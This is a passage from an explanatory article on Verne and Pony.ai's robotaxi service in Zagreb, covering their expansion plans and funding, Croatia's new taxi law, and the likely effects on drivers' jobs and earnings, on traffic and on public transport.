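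Partners such as Verne are important to how Pony.ai hopes to grow. In what it calls an asset-light model, other companies buy and run the cars, while Pony.ai earns money from selling them and licensing its technology. This lets the fleet grow without using up Pony.ai's own cash, but it also moves the risk of having too few passengers to the partner. 虎嗅网 questions whether partners will buy more cars, since those with too few customers have little reason to. At 27 rides a day, the Zagreb service does not yet show enough demand to encourage more orders.

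### Plans for Zagreb and beyond

The companies' plans are far larger than the present service. The table shows the plans they had announced and how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

| Plan | Status |
|---|---|
| More than 100 kilometres of driverless routes in Zagreb, first for Verne's employees | Planned; the known driverless rides run between Buzin and the airport |
| Driverless rides for everyone in Zagreb, with 30 cars | Planned for 2027; the city's rule and the licence are still missing |
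| Service in other European cities | Verne says tests are under way in some |
| London and Manchester | Pony.ai is testing on roads in Manchester and preparing for London |
| More than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe | A target of Pony.ai and Verne |
| A larger funding round for Verne | Announced in October; amount not public |

When Verne presented its two-seater in 2024, it said it had agreements with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East. Two and a half years later, it carries paying customers only in Zagreb. Such an agreement can be little more than a city's willingness to talk, so the number of agreements is a poor guide to how fast the service will spread.

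Pony.ai says it has a pipeline of more than 4,000 robotaxis outside China, but these cars are under negotiation, not firm orders.

British cities have an advantage for the companies because the EU's limit of 1,500 cars per type per year doesn't apply there, so a fleet in London or Manchester wouldn't count towards it. But the companies would need British approval, and the system would have to drive on the left. Pony.ai has some preparation for that from Singapore, where people also drive on the left. In London it would compete with Wayve and Waymo, which already have cars on the roads.

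Popa compared the target of 2,000 cars in Europe with the EU limit, but money may be as much of an obstacle. If a finished robotaxi costs €50,000, which is only an assumption, the 30 cars for Zagreb would cost €1.5 million and 2,000 cars would cost €100 million. Verne could easily pay for the Zagreb cars from the money it has raised, but 2,000 cars would take two thirds of all its private capital to date, not including the cost of staff to run them.

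Marko Pejković, Verne's chief executive, told Mrazović that the next funding round would be significantly larger than the previous ones and would pay for expansion into other cities. He said that existing investors were ready to put in more and that new ones wanted to join. None of this is a signed contract yet, and the investors will probably want to see driverless rides on sale in at least one city first.

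Each new city also brings costs that software can't remove. In a September article by Malus, *Zagreb je prvi europski grad u kojem putnici mogu rezervirati autonomno vozilo*, Annie Duvnjak, who heads autonomous operations at Uber, explained why Uber needs a company like Verne. She said that running such a service takes a local team that understands the market, the regulators and the daily work of a fleet. This helps Verne's position in the partnership, but it also means that Verne has to build such a team in every city and pay it for months before the first fare.

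### The taxi trade and the new law

Croatia opened its taxi market in 2018, which gave app-based services such as Uber and Bolt a clear legal basis and brought many more cars onto the streets. Many of the apps' drivers in Zagreb now come from abroad, including Nepal and India. They often work for small companies that own the cars rather than directly for the platforms.

It is hard to say how many taxi drivers Zagreb has, but a bill the government sent to parliament on 26 June 2026 should help. Under Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2026), a local authority would issue a separate permit for every taxi and publish all permits and vehicles on its website.

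The government asked parliament to treat the bill as urgent. It argued that the growth of the apps had left prices unclear and conditions unequal, and that customers needed protection from unjustified price rises. The main changes for taxis would be:

- An app must show the customer the maximum price and the planned route before the customer gets in.
- Companies still set their own prices, but by a method that the transport minister lays down, with amounts for the start, each kilometre, each minute and waiting.
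- Taxis carry their own type of number plate.
- The agency that issues drivers' cards checks throughout the year that each driver's licence is still valid, and withdraws the card if it isn't.
- A court-ordered driving ban counts against an applicant for a card.
- Police, customs officers and municipal wardens can inspect taxis and their papers.

Much of this would affect Verne, though none of it is aimed at robotaxis. Verne's paid rides most likely count as taxi rides under the law. If so, every robotaxi would need its own permit and taxi plates, and the safety operators would need valid drivers' cards. Anyone could then count Verne's paid fleet on the city's website, without waiting for the company to publish the number. It is less clear how a flat fare of €1.99 would fit a price list based on kilometres and minutes.

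Commercial driverless rides would come under the separate licence for automated transport. For these rides, the bill lets the minister set rules for the cars' exterior markings and for how the ministry tests a new service. The ministry needs the testing rules before it can produce the test report that Verne requires for its licence.

Stricter rules for drivers could also help robotaxis. A driverless car becomes more competitive if the checks reduce the number of people who can drive a taxi or make them more expensive to employ. But if the checks mainly remove companies that break the law and undercut the rest, honest drivers could earn more.

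### How much work could robotaxis take?

At present the service uses more labour than it replaces. A taxi driver who makes 15 trips in a shift could complete all of Verne's 27 daily rides in two shifts. Verne needs about 18 eight-hour operator shifts to keep ten robotaxis on the road for 14 hours, which is roughly nine times as much human work per ride.

This would change quickly without operators. If Verne's 30 cars in 2027 each carried 23 customers a day, as in Guangzhou, they would provide 690 rides. That equals 46 taxi shifts a day, or the work of about 64 drivers working five days a week. Zagreb is probably large enough to absorb that as drivers leave for other jobs. With 1,000 cars, the same calculation gives more than 1,500 shifts a day, which would certainly have a noticeable effect on drivers.

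These sums assume that every robotaxi customer would otherwise have taken a taxi. This is probably often true of rides booked through Uber, because those customers asked for an ordinary car. When one of them accepts a robotaxi instead, a driver loses the trip. But some of the customers who sign up for Verne's own app out of curiosity might otherwise have stayed at home or taken the tram.

Uber's app assigns the trips, and how it does so matters more as the fleet grows. A company that owns robotaxis, or has promised a partner a certain number of rides, has a reason to keep those cars busy and leave drivers the rest. In 2025 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the average Waymo car on Uber in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of the drivers there. Some of that difference comes from the cars running longer hours than a person can drive.

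### What happened in San Francisco and Wuhan

The market research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo's share of ride-hailing in its San Francisco service area rose from nothing in August 2023 to 22% in November 2024. Uber's share fell from 66% to 55% over that time, and Lyft's from 34% to 22%.

Drivers can lose market share without losing trips if the market grows enough. If Waymo has 22% of the market, drivers have 78%, so the whole market would have to grow by 28% for them to have as many trips as before. Some growth is plausible, because tourists took Waymo rides for the experience and some customers prefer to travel without a stranger. Growth of more than a quarter in 15 months seems less likely, so drivers in that area probably lost some trips. The estimates don't show what happened to their earnings, which also depend on fares, tips and how many other people were driving.

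Waymo won these customers while charging more than its competitors. The price comparison firm Obi found in spring 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 on Uber and $14 on Lyft. Expensive robotaxis can take trips from drivers, but they do little to lower fares on the remaining trips.

In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis were much cheaper than ordinary taxis. In 2024, when Baidu had several hundred of them in the city, a local taxi company publicly complained that they were taking away its drivers' livelihoods. The authorities let the service continue. The complaint came from a competitor, and Chinese taxi drivers were also losing income to large numbers of new ride-hailing drivers at the time, so it doesn't establish how much the robotaxis hurt them. But it suggests that low fares can provoke opposition well before robotaxis make up a large part of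 a city's traffic.

Zagreb's robotaxi service started with low fares, as Wuhan's did, but on a far smaller scale. A €1.99 fare to the airport would be alarming for taxi drivers if anyone could get it at any time, but with ten cars, most people can't. It is unclear what Zagreb's taxi drivers think of the service.

### Would a bigger market protect drivers?

Taxi drivers' incomes could fall even if cheaper robotaxi rides make people travel more. Supporters of robotaxis often argue that this extra demand will create enough work for everybody.

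Suppose people in part of Zagreb take 100 taxi rides an hour at €10 each. Robotaxis arrive, all taxi fares fall to €6, and the number of rides grows to 130. If robotaxis carry 40 of them, drivers still have 90, 10% fewer than before. But although people are taking 30% more rides, the drivers' takings fall by almost half, from €1,000 an hour to €540, mostly because of the lower fare.

The effect on taxi drivers depends mainly on how far robotaxis push fares down. That probably won't be far for some years, because Verne has to charge close to a normal fare to cover its cars' costs. It could keep charging less for as long as its investors agree to pay the difference, but that would become very expensive with 2,000 cars.

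Croatia's shortage of workers is a better argument. The population fell by almost 10% between the 2011 and 2021 censuses, and the country issued more than 200,000 work permits to foreigners in 2024. If taxi companies already have to recruit abroad, robotaxis may fill jobs that few people in Croatia want. Demand also rises sharply in the tourist season, and a company can't easily hire and train drivers for only three months of work.

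This argument would be stronger if the cars ran when drivers are hardest to find. At launch, the service stopped at 21:00 and covered only part of the city, so it competed with drivers in the daytime and left the late nights to them. Waiting times, which Uber has for Zagreb, would be a useful test. Extra cars mostly fill a gap if customers often wait a long time for an ordinary taxi, but they mostly take trips from drivers if those drivers often sit waiting for customers.

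A national labour shortage also doesn't protect the people who drive now. A driver from Nepal who borrowed money to come to Croatia, and whose right to stay depends on having a job, can't wait several years for the labour market to adjust.

### The new jobs

Pony.ai's list of costs shows what work people still do in a driverless service. Remote staff advise the cars, ground crews fetch them when they get stuck, and others clean, charge and repair them.

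Robotaxis would create far fewer jobs than they replaced. A taxi on the road for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, needs about two and a half full-time drivers, so 30 taxis need about 74. If one remote employee covers ten cars at a time, 30 robotaxis need seven or eight remote employees for the same hours. Robotaxis also need cleaners, mechanics and ground crews, but only some of that work is new, because ordinary taxis need cleaning and repairs too. If the service created nearly as many jobs as it replaced, it would save very little money.

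Verne's plans affect its operators most directly. They have a licence, special training and more experience of the cars than almost anyone else in Croatia, so some of them could move to the operations centre. But if ten cars now need around 25 full-time operators and 30 driverless cars need a handful of remote staff, there won't be jobs for all of them unless Verne keeps opening new areas where the cars must first run with an operator on board.

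### Public transport and traffic

Up to September, the whole Zagreb fleet averaged about 1,300 kilometres a day, too little to measurably affect the city's traffic.

The best evidence on how larger fleets might affect traffic comes from ordinary ride-hailing, which also lets people travel cheaply by car without driving. In a 2019 study in *Science Advances*, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues examined San Francisco between 2010 and 2016, as Uber and Lyft grew. Time lost to congestion on weekdays rose by 62%. Using a traffic model that accounted for growth in the city's population and jobs, they estimated that it would have risen by only 22% without the two services. Some of the extra traffic came from cars driving around empty, and some from people who would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken the bus.

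Erhardt and other researchers later estimated that ride-hailing had reduced the number of bus passengers in San Francisco by about 10%. Both results depend on a model of what would have happened without ride-hailing, and other cities may differ. Still, they are evidence against the early hope that ride-hailing would mainly replace private cars.

Robotaxis could add more traffic than ride-hailing did, because sending an empty car across the city costs little when there is no driver to pay. But they could also be easier to control. A company can program every car to wait outside the centre until somebody books it, or not to stop in cycle lanes, and such rules are hard to enforce with thousands of individual drivers.

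The robotaxi fare affects how much Verne competes with Zagreb's public transport. When Croatia adopted the euro in 2023, a 90-minute ticket for the city's trams and buses cost €1.33. Two people sharing a robotaxi for €1.99 would pay about €1 each and travel door to door. If Verne offered that price with hundreds of cars, it would draw many passengers away from the trams. At €10, the robotaxis would compete mostly with taxis and private cars.

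The 2024 transport bill lets automated taxis use public transport lanes. A few cars make little difference, but a long line of them could delay a bus carrying 80 people. If the fleet grows, Zagreb could bar robotaxis from those lanes at busy times, if national law allows it, or charge companies for each kilometre their cars drive empty. To apply that charge, the city would need the cars' mileage with and without passengers, which it could request before approving the first driverless service.
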